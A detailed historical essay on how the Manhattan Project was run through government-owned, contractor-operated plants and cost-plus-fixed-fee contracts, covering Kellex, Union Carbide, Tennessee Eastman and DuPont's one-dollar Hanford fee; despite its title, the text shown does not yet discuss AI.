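# How the Manhattan Project Worked Through DuPont, Union Carbide and the University of California, and What Its Contracts Imply for AI

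## Government-owned plants run by private contractors

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that produced the first atomic bombs, with British and Canadian help, during the Second World War. The US Army took charge of it in the summer of 1942 and handed it to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, at the end of 1946. It cost nearly $2 billion and employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. Most of them worked for private companies, and a smaller number worked for universities. The government owned almost all of the plants they worked in.

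An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split in a very fast chain reaction, and in 1942 physicists had two candidates, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which has the same chemistry and almost the same mass, so separating the two ("enriching" the uranium) takes a vast plant. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but it forms in a nuclear reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Chemists then extract it from the intensely radioactive fuel. Nobody knew which route would succeed, so the Army paid for both. Someone also had to design a weapon that would set off the material.

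The project had three main sites. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, officially the Clinton Engineer Works, contractors enriched uranium and ran a pilot plant for plutonium. At Hanford, on the Columbia River in Washington State, DuPont made plutonium in bulk. At Los Alamos in New Mexico, scientists designed the bombs. The research behind Hanford came from the Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) at the University of Chicago, where Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first controlled chain reaction on 2 December 1942. The Manhattan District, part of the Army Corps of Engineers, ran the project. The Army created it in August 1942, and Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had just supervised the building of the Pentagon, took command in September. All three Hanford reactors were running by February 1945. Hanford plutonium went into the test explosion of 16 July 1945 and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki on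 9 August. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima three days earlier used uranium from Oak Ridge.

More than 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's money went to making enriched uranium and plutonium. The largest enrichment plant, K-25, cost $512 million, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014), and DuPont's plutonium work cost about half a billion dollars. Together, they account for roughly half the project's total spending.

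| Plant or laboratory | Purpose | Designed or built by | Run during the war by |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers | Kellex (design), J. A. Jones (construction) | Union Carbide |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium with magnets | Stone and Webster | Tennessee Eastman |
| Clinton Laboratories, Oak Ridge | Pilot plant for plutonium | DuPont | University of Chicago; Monsanto from July 1945 |
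| Hanford, Washington | Plutonium in quantity | DuPont | DuPont |
| Met Lab, Chicago | Reactor physics and plutonium chemistry | On the university's campus | University of Chicago |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Weapon design | The Army | University of California |

### What the arrangement was

The War Department called most of these places "government-owned, contractor-operated", or GOCO. The government owns the site, the plant and what it produces. The operating contractor, a firm or university, employs and manages the people who run the plant day to day. Each contract sets the fee, who pays when something goes wrong and who has the final say on designs, and these terms varied a good deal in the Manhattan District.

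Under these contracts, the government owned more than the land and buildings. According to the Manhattan District's official history of Clinton Laboratories, the University of Chicago agreed that all materials, tools, machinery and supplies, all data and notes on the process, and all patent rights would be the government's sole property. The university merely had custody of them while the contract ran.

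The older American way of making weapons was the arsenal, which the government owned and public employees ran. The navy's powder factory at Indian Head, Maryland, was one example. The government also owns a GOCO plant, but the contractor employs the workers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Arsenal Act* traces the requirement that the Army have its supplies made in government factories or arsenals to the years just after the First World War, when defence budgets were shrinking and legislators feared losing the government's in-house capacity.

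A private supplier, by contrast, owns and runs its plant, and the government only buys the product. The bomb project had many such suppliers. Mallinckrodt Chemical Works in St Louis prepared extremely pure uranium compounds for the Met Lab from April 1942. Edgar Sengier, a Belgian mining executive, had shipped about 1,250 metric tons of Congolese uranium ore to New York before the Army had a use for it, and the Manhattan District bought all of it at $1.60 a pound.

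Nationalization differs from GOCO, though the two are easily confused because both involve a great deal of public property. When a state nationalizes a company, it acquires the company's shares, factories and staff. DuPont still belonged to its stockholders, and its board voted on whether to take the plutonium job at all. At Hanford, the government owned a new plant that had never been DuPont's.

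Of these arrangements, research grants are the least like a GOCO plant. A grant supports work that scientists do in their own laboratory, largely to their own plan, and the funder does not normally acquire the laboratory or direct its daily business. A wartime research contract was tighter because it named the work to be done, but a university could still do that work on its own premises. This makes the Met Lab hard to place in the table. Fermi built his reactor under the stands of the University of Chicago's football field, and much of the laboratory's work took place on campus. By the strict definition that is contract research, and the university became a GOCO operator only when it took on the pilot plant in Tennessee.

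### Precedents in ordnance and research

Government-owned plants run by private contractors predated the Manhattan Project, as did most of the financial arrangements that the Manhattan District used. In the summer of 1940, with France beaten and the American army small, the U.S. Congress (1940) passed an act "to expedite the strengthening of the national defense". It authorised the Secretary of War to build munitions plants at public expense, without competitive bidding if necessary, and to have them run either by government personnel or "through the agency of selected qualified commercial manufacturers". The act banned contracts that paid a percentage of cost, under which a contractor earns more by spending more, and expressly permitted cost plus a fixed fee. It also let the Secretary advance up to 30 percent of a contract's price before delivery.

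The War Department used these powers heavily. The United States owned 73 GOCO ammunition plants at the war's peak, according to the reference article *Government-owned, contractor-operated*. Most of the new plants for aircraft and aircraft engines were also government-owned and contractor-operated, according to the National Council on Public History's *American World War II Home Front Heritage City Criteria Essays* (2025). At the Twin Cities Ordnance Plant in Minnesota, an ordinary GOCO ammunition plant, the Federal Cartridge Corporation broke ground on 28 August 1941 and was producing cartridges by 2 February 1942. The plant employed about 26,000 people at its peak and had made more than four billion rounds by the end of the war, as recorded in *Twin Cities Army Ammunition Plant (U.S.)*, an entry in the archival database SNAC.

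Several of the people and companies that worked on the bomb plants had gained experience in this programme. Kenneth Nichols, second in command of the Manhattan District from its first weeks, had recently built a $128 million TNT plant in Pennsylvania. M. W. Kellogg, the engineering firm that set up Kellex to design K-25, had worked with Groves on an ordnance plant in Louisiana. Tennessee Eastman had already run a government-owned plant in a nearby Tennessee town. It came to Oak Ridge with a complete wage and salary schedule from that work, and the other industrial contractors there largely copied it, as the Manhattan District noted in the personnel volume of its history.

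The scientific contracts had a different origin. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a civilian agency under the engineer Vannevar Bush, had paid universities to do war research under contract since 1941, and one of these contracts funded the Met Lab when it opened in early 1942. The arrangement worked well for research, but Bush knew it was unsuitable for building factories, and in December 1941 he recommended that the Army Corps of Engineers do the construction. In a passage of his memoir reprinted in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending in a normal*, Groves gave Bush unusual credit for admitting the limits of his own organisation. The Manhattan District then took over the OSRD's contracts, phasing out the last of those at the Met Lab in April 1943, and wrote its own on the same pattern.

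### What was new in 1942

On the industrial side, the arrangement was less of an innovation than the project's reputation suggests. Public ownership with private management was standard practice in ordnance by the time DuPont signed. Older precedents included government-financed armour plants for the navy and gun-forging plants for the army.

The novelty was in what the contractors had agreed to make. Federal Cartridge knew how to make cartridges, but nobody had ever manufactured plutonium. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's published account of the project, producing one gram of plutonium a day required running a reactor at 500 to 1,500 kilowatts. The only reactor in existence at the start of 1943 could produce just 0.2 kilowatts, so even a gram a day meant multiplying its power at least 2,500 times, and the planned output was much larger. Chemists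 were designing a separation plant from experiments on half a milligram of plutonium. Smyth comments that no sane engineer would attempt such a jump in peacetime. Similarly, the K-25 building was a third complete before Kellex had a barrier that worked.

A company can quote a price for a billion cartridges, and an inspector can check them. The Hanford contract had to be written differently because nobody could quote a price for the work or define good performance in advance.

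The laboratories broke with precedent more than the factories did. Universities had taken government grants and contracts for research before, but they had not regularly run government-owned laboratories on federal land, with no fixed end to the work. They began to do so at Clinton and Los Alamos. After the war, the government continued to have big manufacturers run the factories and big universities run the laboratories.

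### Why the Army did not hire the workforce itself

The 1940 act allowed the Secretary of War to run plants with government personnel, and some of the Chicago scientists thought the Army should consider it. When Groves visited the Met Lab in October 1942, several of them told him that they would design and build the plutonium plant themselves if he gave them fifty to a hundred junior engineers and draftsmen. They said a private company, or possibly the Civil Service, could then operate it. Groves thought this absurd. In his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *It had taken them many years to get nylon into mass production* (2025), he writes that building the plant eventually took 45,000 workers and strained even DuPont.

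The comparison is a little unfair, since the scientists were asking for designers and presumably did not expect a hundred draftsmen to build the plant. Groves was also defending his own choice of contractor. But the records of the small pilot plant at Clinton support his main point, that building a factory is mostly organisation. DuPont's head office in Wilmington, Delaware, placed some 1,300 purchase orders for that plant through its existing purchasing department. Its field office placed over 5,000 more, and the company let 26 subcontracts. All this was for a plant that cost about $12 million under DuPont's contract, perhaps a fortieth of the whole plutonium job. An Army office starting from nothing would first have had to assemble the buyers, estimators, draftsmen and foremen and teach them to work together. DuPont signed a letter contract (a short binding agreement that lets work begin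 before the full terms are ready) for the full-scale plant on 21 December 1942, and the plant's third reactor was running about 26 months later.

A contractor needed spare capacity as well as an existing organisation. The Army originally chose Stone and Webster, a large engineering firm, for the whole project. By October 1942 the work was plainly too scattered and too technical for one company to do at the required pace, so Groves took the plutonium plants away from Stone and Webster and turned to DuPont.

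Corporations also paid technical staff between 150 and 250 percent of what the government or a university paid for equivalent work. In the summer of 1942, DuPont had lent a few specialists to the University of Chicago, which put them on its own payroll but could not match their company benefits. DuPont's managers did not think it right to ask long-serving employees to give up rank, salary and benefits to become underpaid civil servants for the rest of the war, and they had plenty of other war work to offer them. Under a GOCO contract, an engineer could move to Hanford and remain a DuPont employee, with the same pay scale and seniority.

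Contractors followed their customary pay policies within national wage controls, and salaries above $9,000 a year needed approval from Groves and the Under Secretary of War. Academics seem to have pushed hardest for higher pay. The Manhattan District recorded that in many cases scientists asked for more than it considered justified, and that it paid because the project could not succeed without them.

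According to the personnel history, the project needed everyone from common labourers to Nobel Prize winners. It got its scientists, professionals and supervisors mainly by contracting with the institutions that already employed them. The government did much of the recruiting of labourers and plant operators itself. The US Employment Service hired for the contractors and gave the bomb plants priority over other employers when referring applicants. A special scheme borrowed electricians from their firms for ninety days at a time. Even with this help, the labour available at Clinton in the summer of 1943 could do only three-quarters of the scheduled construction, so DuPont subsidised 23 buses and turned an abandoned schoolhouse into barracks.

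A government workforce may still have been possible. The electricity for Clinton Laboratories came from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that had built and run large dams with its own employees. The 1940 act had let the Secretary of War hire supervising and construction engineers outside civil-service rules until the end of 1941, and Congress could have granted a similar waiver again. That would have dealt with the rules and perhaps with the pay, but it would not have given Groves a department of chemical engineers who had just spent years bringing nylon into mass production, the kind of staff he was short of in late 1942.

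### Two hard cases

Clinton Laboratories can seem a poor fit for the definition because two institutions shared it. DuPont designed and built the pilot plant under one contract, and the University of Chicago ran it under another. Arthur Compton, who directed the Met Lab, had planned to put the experimental reactor and the chemical separation plant on the Chicago campus. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee overseeing the research judged it safer to keep them out of a populous area, and the pilot plant went to Oak Ridge.

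The Manhattan District had considered letting DuPont operate it as well, but decided against this because DuPont was overcommitted, the Met Lab had done most of the research, and it seemed unwise to make one contractor responsible for the entire plutonium effort. In practice, the two organizations' roles overlapped. DuPont was reluctant to take responsibility for the adequacy of a design with no successful precedent, so the Met Lab's staff approved every drawing. DuPont also lent the university many key technical people, partly to train them for Hanford. The Army added 113 technically trained soldiers to a staff that peaked at 1,513.

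Clinton was still a GOCO laboratory, with the University of Chicago as its operating contractor. The term depends on who owns a site and who runs it, and DuPont's role at Clinton was construction. The two roles are easy to confuse because DuPont both built and ran Hanford. In July 1945 the government replaced the university with Monsanto, a chemical company, without having to buy or move the laboratory, which is good evidence that its ownership was real. Monsanto took over the facilities and supplies, along with the liabilities from Chicago's time as operator. The work went on much as before, and the director, Martin Whitaker, stayed in his post for another eleven months.

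The other hard case is DuPont. While one part of the company was building and running Hanford, other departments supplied materials to the project under ordinary contracts. Those sales were not part of the GOCO arrangement if the department made the material in DuPont's own works and sold it at a price. In those sales DuPont, like Mallinckrodt, was a supplier that owned its plant. The GOCO label therefore belongs to a particular plant under a particular contract, and a company can be an operating contractor in Washington State while acting as an ordinary supplier in Delaware. The terms DuPont accepted for Hanford, including its fee of one dollar, cannot be used to work out what it earned on goods from its own factories. The 1940 act also provided for government-owned facilities inside privately owned plants, and these can be classified only by checking who owned each piece of property.

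## Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts and Union Carbide at Oak Ridge

The firms that designed, built and ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge worked mainly for cost plus a fixed fee. The government repaid what they properly spent on the job and added a fee that did not rise if the job cost more. DuPont's Hanford contract had the same form, with a fee of one dollar. Frank Gilbreth, a building contractor and early industrial engineer, had described such terms in a trade magazine in 1907, and the US government began using cost-plus contracts in the First World War.

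### How a contract ran

The contract for designing K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant, followed the usual order. On 10 December 1942 the Military Policy Committee, which steered the bomb project, authorised Groves to hire M. W. Kellogg as engineer for a full-scale plant. Four days later Kellogg had a letter contract, numbered W-7405-eng-23, to design the plant and procure its equipment. A separate secret letter of the same date set the quantity and purity of the enriched uranium the plant should produce.

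Kellogg and the Army put off agreeing on the money. According to the Manhattan District's history of the plant's design, nobody could settle a realistic scope or cost until the engineers had worked through several basic problems. The two sides signed the formal contract in April 1944 and backdated it to 14 December 1942. By the time they signed, Kellogg's engineers had been at work for sixteen months, and the builders had been on the main site for almost six.

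The formal contract needed a cost estimate, mostly because the negotiators based the fee on it. They assumed thirty months of service and agreed on a fee of about $2.5 million. The estimated cost was apparently about $264 million, which makes the fee a little under 1 percent. The Under Secretary of War approved the fee and then the contract. The estimate was close to the Manhattan District's 1946 forecast of about $275 million for K-25's design, engineering and procurement, but the negotiators had made it after more than half of the thirty months had passed.

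Once work began, the contractor paid its staff and suppliers and claimed the money back. The War Department's *Administrative Audit Procedures for Cost-Plus-A-Fixed-Fee Supply Contracts* (1946), which implemented a directive of May 1942, sets out the procedure. It covers supply contracts in general, so it describes normal practice rather than what auditors did at K-25, although the Corps of Engineers, the Manhattan District's parent organisation, received 300 copies.

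The auditor checked whether the contract allowed each cost and whether the contractor had incurred it. For direct charges, such as pipe or a pipefitter's wages, the contractor also had to have paid already. The contractor signed a certificate that its claim was "correct and just", which put it in much the same legal position as someone signing a tax return. It could claim costs that might not be allowable if it listed them separately and disclosed the facts.

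The War Department wanted contractors repaid quickly so that they could put the money back into production, but it also wanted auditors to watch total spending. Each contract stated a maximum cost, and an auditor who saw that spending would exceed it had to warn the contracting officer, who administered the contract for the government. Someone therefore had to approve an overrun before the government would pay for it.

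Overhead was harder to audit because a company's head office and purchasing department serve all its jobs, while a pipefitter at K-25 works on only one. The overhead allowance paid the contract's share of such costs, and the auditor had to judge whether the company had divided them fairly between its government and commercial work. The War Department made monthly payments on account, deliberately a little below the expected amount, and settled the difference when the contractor submitted a final claim. It expected most of the difficult questions about allowable costs to concern overhead or miscellaneous charges. The manual has separate sections on entertainment, advertising, staff bonuses, gifts to charity, lawyers' fees, and wages for 15 and 16 August 1945, the two days after President Truman announced the Japanese surrender.

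Auditors did some of this work on the factory floor. They watched paymasters hand out wages, looked for idle equipment and checked time tickets soon after the work was done, because nobody could reconstruct such things a year later. They also reviewed the contractor's controls and checked more transactions where the controls were poor. A plant that worked on a single government contract was the easiest to audit, since almost all its costs were direct and appeared on invoices and payrolls. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, normally required the original of every invoice. It also required a copy of every purchase order except those under $5,000 that had not involved a bid.

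At the end of the job, the contractor presented its final overhead claim, the auditors dealt with any remaining disputes, and the government paid the rest of the fee. The Army could stop the work early, but it would still owe money on everything it had ordered. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview (Part 3)*, Nichols recalled that the Manhattan District normally kept enough money to meet its commitments and close the project down, but did not ask at the outset for enough to finish it.

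### Why not a fixed price or a percentage?

Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor quotes a price, keeps whatever it saves and pays for any overrun. This requires both sides to know roughly what is being bought. The contract with Stone and Webster, the engineering firm that built Y-12, shows how little either side knew in 1942.

Stone and Webster's original contract, W-7401-eng-13, dated from 29 June 1942 and put the cost of the work at $66 million. Supplements raised the estimate to $150 million in June 1943 and $346 million in July 1944. Someone later changed the last figure in pencil to $390 million, according to *Y-12, Early Records from the National Archives at Atlanta* (2012), a short article from the present-day plant. Much of the increase came from work that nobody had planned at the start, rather than from a bad original estimate. By 1944 the contract covered alterations to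 a plant in British Columbia and a laboratory in Chicago, along with new buildings at Y-12 for changes in the process.

The July 1944 supplement set Stone and Webster's fee at $2.9 million, which is 0.84 percent of $346 million. The table starts from those figures and shows what the firm would have earned under each type of contract if its costs had changed while the work stayed the same.

| Type of contract | Costs fall by half, to $173 million | Costs match the estimate, $346 million | Costs double, to $692 million |
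|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $348.9 million | Profit of $175.9 million | Profit of $2.9 million | Loss of $343.1 million |
| Cost plus 0.84 percent | Fee of $1.45 million | Fee of $2.9 million | Fee of $5.8 million |
| Cost plus fixed fee | Fee of $2.9 million | Fee of $2.9 million | Fee of $2.9 million |

No sensible company would have signed the fixed-price version. A bidder who feared that costs might double would have asked for about $700 million, and if costs had not risen, the government would have paid it a profit of about $350 million. A bidder who asked for too little might have gone bankrupt halfway through, and the Army would still have needed the plant. Because the process was still experimental, the Army's contract with Kellogg released the company from any guarantee that the plant could be designed, built or operated successfully. A fixed price is hard to reconcile with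 that release, since it amounts to a promise to deliver a working plant for a stated sum.

Fixed prices also make it awkward for the customer to change its mind. *Nurturing the Industrial Accelerator Technology Base in the US* (2022) discusses companies that develop parts for particle accelerators. The laboratories that buy from them all but insist on fixed prices, so the supplier pays when a laboratory enlarges the job. Under cost plus a fixed fee, the laboratory would pay for its own changes, which would give it a reason to make fewer of them. The paper takes the suppliers' side, but the point applies well to K-25, because Kellogg could hardly have set a price in 1942 that allowed for the Army's later changes. The first specification called for uranium enriched to 90 percent. In August 1943 the Army reduced that to about 36 percent, and in March 1945 it added a second plant, K-27.

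Paying a percentage of cost would have handled the uncertainty just as well, but Congress had banned it in 1940 because the fee doubles when the cost doubles, as the table shows. At Stone and Webster's rate, the incentive to overspend was rather weak, at about $8,400 for each extra million dollars spent. It is stronger at the margins companies expect in peacetime. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) models a contractor that earns 8 percent on top of its costs. If costs run 60 percent over, its margin is still 8 percent, so its profit in dollars rises by 60 percent. Under the paper's fixed-price terms, the same overrun produces a margin of minus 12.25 percent. If the 8 percent had been a fixed fee, calculated once on the original estimate, the overrun would have left the contractor's profit in dollars unchanged and reduced its margin to 5 percent.

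### Three main contractors for one plant

K-25 pumped uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive gas, through barriers with microscopic holes. The molecules that contain uranium-235 are about 1 percent lighter than the others and pass through slightly more readily. A single pass enriches the gas only slightly, so the plant repeated the step in 2,892 stages, each feeding the next. The Army hired separate contractors to design, build and operate the plant.

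Kellogg did the design through a separate subsidiary, Kellex, which helped with secrecy and made the accounts easier to keep. In March 1945 Kellex employed 1,676 people, 354 of them in the field. The Manhattan District listed several unusual terms in the Kellex contract besides the lack of a guarantee. One let the company pay its senior people in New York more than the $9,000 a year the War Department normally allowed on cost-plus-fixed-fee work. The limit still applied to staff at the plant site.

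Another unusual term concerned working capital. If Kellogg had paid suppliers and claimed the money back later, it would in effect have lent the government a very large sum for a few weeks. Kellogg asked for relief, and the government then bought much of the equipment itself under ordinary supply contracts, while Kellex handled the inspections and tests as the contracting officer's technical representative. Ninety-six contractors supplied major items of equipment. Chrysler, for example, used a whole Detroit factory to make diffusers, the tanks that held the barriers, and shipped more than 3,500 of them.

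J. A. Jones, a construction company from North Carolina, built most of the plant under Kellex's supervision. Work on the main site began in October 1943, and the construction workforce peaked at 25,266 in May 1945. A second firm, Ford, Bacon & Davis, built the plant that cleaned and treated equipment before installation.

Carbide and Carbon Chemicals, a subsidiary of Union Carbide, operated the plant. It signed contract W-7405-eng-26 on 18 January 1943, nine months before construction of the main buildings began and about two years before there was anything to operate. Carbide used the time to check the design. According to *A History of Union Carbide Corporation*, a sympathetic account of the company, Carbide had to review and approve Kellex's engineering. Clark Center, a Carbide manager who first oversaw the design, later ran the plant, so at least one of the reviewers had a strong personal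 interest in finding mistakes before it was built. Carbide's researchers also helped develop the barrier, the subject of a long dispute among the project's scientists and engineers.

Parts of the plant were in production by March 1945. Shortly before that, the Army had also put Carbide, which would use the results of the diffusion research, in charge of the Columbia University laboratory where much of it had taken place. The Manhattan District dated the transfer to 1 February 1945, though other accounts give 1 March. The District made the transfer by modifying an existing contract, W-7405-eng-26, which already had terms for repaying Carbide's costs. Carbide's role at Oak Ridge grew again after the war.

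### What the operators earned

Carbide's fee for running K-25 was $75,000 a month, or $900,000 a year. It rose to $96,000 a month when the company took on K-27. The fee increased 28 percent for about 19 percent more stages, though K-27 was a separate plant with its own auxiliary systems.

Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak, ran Y-12, which separated uranium in large loops of magnets and vacuum tanks that its staff called racetracks. The company's fee depended on the size of the plant. It was $22,500 a month, plus $7,500 for each of the first seven racetracks and $4,000 for each one after that. With seven racetracks the fee came to $75,000, the same as Carbide's, and with ten it would have been $87,000.

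Neither Tennessee Eastman's fee nor Carbide's depended on how much uranium the company produced or how much it spent. Tennessee Eastman's fee rose as its plant grew, and Carbide's rose when it took over K-27, because each company had more to manage. A bonus for output would have been difficult to design because output depended heavily on barriers and magnets that others had developed and on targets that the Army kept revising.

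Kellex's $2.5 million fee, spread over the thirty months in its contract, comes to about $83,000 a month. Three quite different jobs thus paid between about $75,000 and $100,000 a month. Although the fees were officially calculated from estimated cost, the negotiators may have had a rough monthly rate in mind for the full attention of a large company's managers. Smaller suppliers could get a much higher percentage. Metal Hydrides, a Massachusetts company, was one of only two able to make uranium metal in any quantity when the Manhattan District began, and its fixed fee was 4 percent of its estimated cost per pound.

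These were small sums for Union Carbide. A full year's fee for both plants came to less than 0.3 percent of the company's sales in 1946, which were $416 million. That was the first year for which it published sales. *A History of Union Carbide Corporation* calls the annual fee "modest", which seems fair. But almost any fee, even 1 percent of cost, would look good as a return on Carbide's own investment, because the government had put up the capital. Carbide did not own the plant, had little of its own money tied up in it, and contributed mainly managers and knowledge.

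### Incentives and their gaps

A contractor on a fixed fee earns nothing extra by padding its costs. Kellex, for example, would have received the same fee whether it specified a thicker pipe than it needed or a thinner one, and the government paid for the pipe. A company on these terms also has no financial reason to save money, and when in doubt it will tend to choose the safer, more expensive option.

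At K-25, the Army wanted to guard against delay, and the cost-plus-fixed-fee contract let the engineers spend heavily to do it. The designers included a building to purify the uranium hexafluoride before it entered the plant, but the suppliers' gas was already pure enough, and the building was never used for that purpose. They also gave the plant its own power station, which could generate current at variable frequencies, though almost everything ended up running on the ordinary 60 cycles. A contractor on a fixed price would have thought harder about both. Neither was necessarily a mistake, because in 1943 nobody knew how pure the gas would be, and a power failure could have set the plant back by weeks.

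The fixed fee could also change. It stayed the same if a given job cost more, but the parties could renegotiate it if the job itself changed. Under its July 1944 supplement, Stone and Webster was "entitled to an adjustment of the fixed fee" because the work had grown. An overrun is fairly easy to tell from a change of scope when the product is familiar, but often not when the process is untried. If a magnet design fails and the contractor builds a different one, the extra work could be classed as either. A contractor therefore had some reason to describe overruns as changes of scope. Kellogg's fee had a related weakness. The parties agreed on it sixteen months into the work, so money the company had already spent could raise the estimate on which they based the fee. There is no sign that either firm exploited these weaknesses, and fees below 1 percent do not suggest that either did so successfully.

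Shifting costs was probably a bigger temptation than inflating them. If a company charged $100,000 of its ordinary head-office expenses to a government contract, its fee would not change, but its commercial business would be $100,000 more profitable. A fixed fee does not prevent this, which helps explain why the War Department wanted its auditors to save their time for overhead. A company could also buy materials for the government's plant from another of its divisions, and the manual has a section on such transfers. Kellex was less exposed to these problems because it had one customer and one job. Carbide, according to its own history, kept its nuclear work at arm's length from its commercial operations.

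The Army used oversight as well as the fee to keep costs down. The Manhattan District had to approve subcontracts and the higher salaries. Its New York office, which administered the design contracts, grew from about 20 people to more than 70. This was a small staff to supervise a company of Kellex's size, but it worked in the same building as Kellex's engineers and could see what was going on. The Army could also move work from one contractor to another, as it did when Columbia lost its laboratory. This threat was weaker against Carbide, the operator of K-25. Replacing Carbide in the spring of 1945, as the plant was starting up, would have caused a delay when the Army was spending hundreds of millions of dollars to save time.

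A shortage of people probably did as much as any of these rules to discourage waste. Carbide was also producing polyethylene, the plastic that insulated radar cables, and designing government plants to make the ingredients of synthetic rubber. George Felbeck had to stop leading the polyethylene work to take charge of the company's part in the bomb project. A company gains little by prolonging a job when its fee stays the same and its best engineers are needed elsewhere. This argument is weaker for ordinary labour, since a company could keep more workers than it needed at the government's expense, with only the auditors' floor checks to discourage it.

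Carbide also had rewards outside the contract. It learned how to run a kind of plant that existed nowhere else, which made it the obvious candidate for similar work later. It could also reasonably expect government plants to be useful in other ways. After the war it bought the government plant at Institute, West Virginia, where it had made butadiene for synthetic rubber, and converted it to other petrochemicals. These hopes would have encouraged the company to do the job well and stay on good terms with the Army, but not to keep costs down.

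Patriotism is harder to measure. *A History of Union Carbide Corporation* points out that the company's earnings were flat from 1940 to 1945 although its plants ran at full capacity, and takes this as evidence that the company did not exploit the war. That may be true, but heavy wartime taxes on profits would have produced similar earnings. The earnings also reveal little about K-25, because the fee was too small to affect them much.

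The Army wanted these firms to build quickly more than it wanted them to save money. When it added K-27, it told the contractors to copy one of K-25's existing sections as closely as they could. According to the Manhattan District, they made only the changes that were necessary or that offered a significant benefit without delaying construction. A contract that rewarded economy would have encouraged the engineers to look for cheaper designs when the Army wanted them to stop redesigning and build.

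## DuPont's one-dollar fee and the protection it received

DuPont accepted a fee of one dollar for Hanford and gave up patent rights that other contractors kept. The government agreed to pay for almost anything that went wrong. Patriotism, the usual explanation for the fee, was part of the reason, but Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president at the time, gave a more complicated account.

### The negotiation

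Groves began trying to recruit DuPont soon after he took command in September 1942. At that point the Army had told the company only that the specialists it had lent to the University of Chicago that summer were doing work of great military importance. On 3 October DuPont agreed to help design a plant for recovering plutonium, without knowing how the plutonium would be made or what it was for. This account comes from the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, a joint statement drafted for the government, DuPont and the University of Chicago to sign shortly before the formal contract. The memorandum is careful but hardly neutral, since DuPont wanted its reluctance in writing.

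At the end of October, Groves told two DuPont executives, Willis Harrington and Charles Stine, what the project was. They protested that the company knew no physics and that the project seemed beyond human capability. DuPont nevertheless sent a team to Chicago for three days in early November. The team reported grave difficulties but "no apparent fatal obstacles", provided that experiments still to be done turned out well.

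On 10 November Groves, Nichols and Compton met DuPont's executive committee in Wilmington. Groves assured Carpenter that President Roosevelt, the Secretary of War and the Army's Chief of Staff all considered the work of the utmost importance. According to his memoir, excerpted by Isegoria, he also argued that the Axis powers might soon have plutonium or uranium-235 of their own, that the only defence against such weapons was the fear of retaliation, and that an American bomb that came in time would shorten the war and save tens of thousands of American lives. Groves believed that the last argument did most to persuade the committee, while Carpenter remembered the race with Germany.

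DuPont did not agree at once. Its people had learned in Chicago that scientists elsewhere were working on two other processes with the same military purpose, and they suggested that the government compare all three before committing to plutonium. The government set up a committee of five under Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer, with three members from DuPont. According to Atomic Archive, Groves put them there to draw the company further in. That may well be true, but the comparison was also a sensible request from a reluctant contractor. The review took six days. One member, the DuPont engineer Crawford Greenewalt, was passing back through Chicago on 2 December and watched the first run of Fermi's reactor.

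After the committee reported, the government asked DuPont again. The company repeated that it was reluctant and inexperienced, but the government insisted, and DuPont signed the letter contract on 21 December. Its nine-member executive committee had made the decision, and the board then ratified it.

### Why DuPont hesitated

DuPont's engineers objected to the schedule. They told Groves that even in chemistry they would not design a large plant without long laboratory research and then a trial on an intermediate scale. At Hanford they would have to design the full-sized plant and the pilot plant at the same time. The goal was about a pound of plutonium a day, and by September 1943 scientists had made about four-millionths of a pound in total, by a different method. Carpenter compared the request to a job involving perpetual motion. DuPont also had as much war work as it could comfortably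 handle, including building and running several large government plants.

The danger worried the company more than the possibility of failure. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* describes what would happen if the cooling water stopped and the control rods did not go in. The water in the hottest tubes would boil within three seconds. Because water absorbs neutrons, the chain reaction would speed up as steam pushed the water out of the reactor, producing far more heat. The uranium might then vaporise, burst the reactor apart and catch fire in the air. The radioactive smoke would kill or injure anyone in its path until it had spread thinly enough. According to the memorandum, the rising temperature would probably slow the reaction before the uranium melted, but nobody had yet shown this conclusively. Even if it did, the thin aluminium jackets around the uranium could melt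 at a much lower temperature and let the uranium burn.

DuPont was negotiating for protection, so it had a reason to describe the hazards vividly, but the Army also took them seriously. It was buying or leasing about 620 square miles for the plant, and had looked for a site with no town of more than 1,000 people within 20 miles of the operating area.

DuPont also worried about being called a war profiteer again. It had supplied 40 percent of the gunpowder the Allies used in the First World War, about 1.5 billion pounds, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, and it had made large profits. Critics later accused it and other munitions makers of encouraging the war to make money. In 1934 a popular book called them "merchants of death", and a Senate committee under Gerald Nye questioned members of the du Pont family about their wartime business.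 Carpenter thought the accusation silly, because war disrupts a company's ordinary trade, but he expected to hear it again. He had some reason to, since Compton warned Groves that some of his own scientists would object to DuPont in particular because it was the symbol of large industry.

Carpenter discussed the one-dollar fee in a 1965 interview with the journalist Stephane Groueff (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Walter S. Carpenter's Interview*). He said turning down a profit was "not entirely unselfish on our part" and gave the criticism after the First World War as the first reason. He then said the possible losses were "cataclysmic" and could have wiped out the company, so DuPont insisted that the government carry them. He thought refusing a profit might have had some bearing on those terms.

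### The fee, the costs and the patents

The letter contract of December 1942 led to two formal contracts, one for the pilot plant at Clinton and another, W-7412-eng-1, for Hanford. The parties signed the Hanford contract on 6 November 1943 and backdated it to 3 October 1942, when DuPont took its first job for the Manhattan District. Long extracts survive as an attachment to The Aerospace Corporation's *Authority Review* (1985), a study that helped the Department of Energy decide whether it had the authority to clean up private workshops that had handled uranium during the war.

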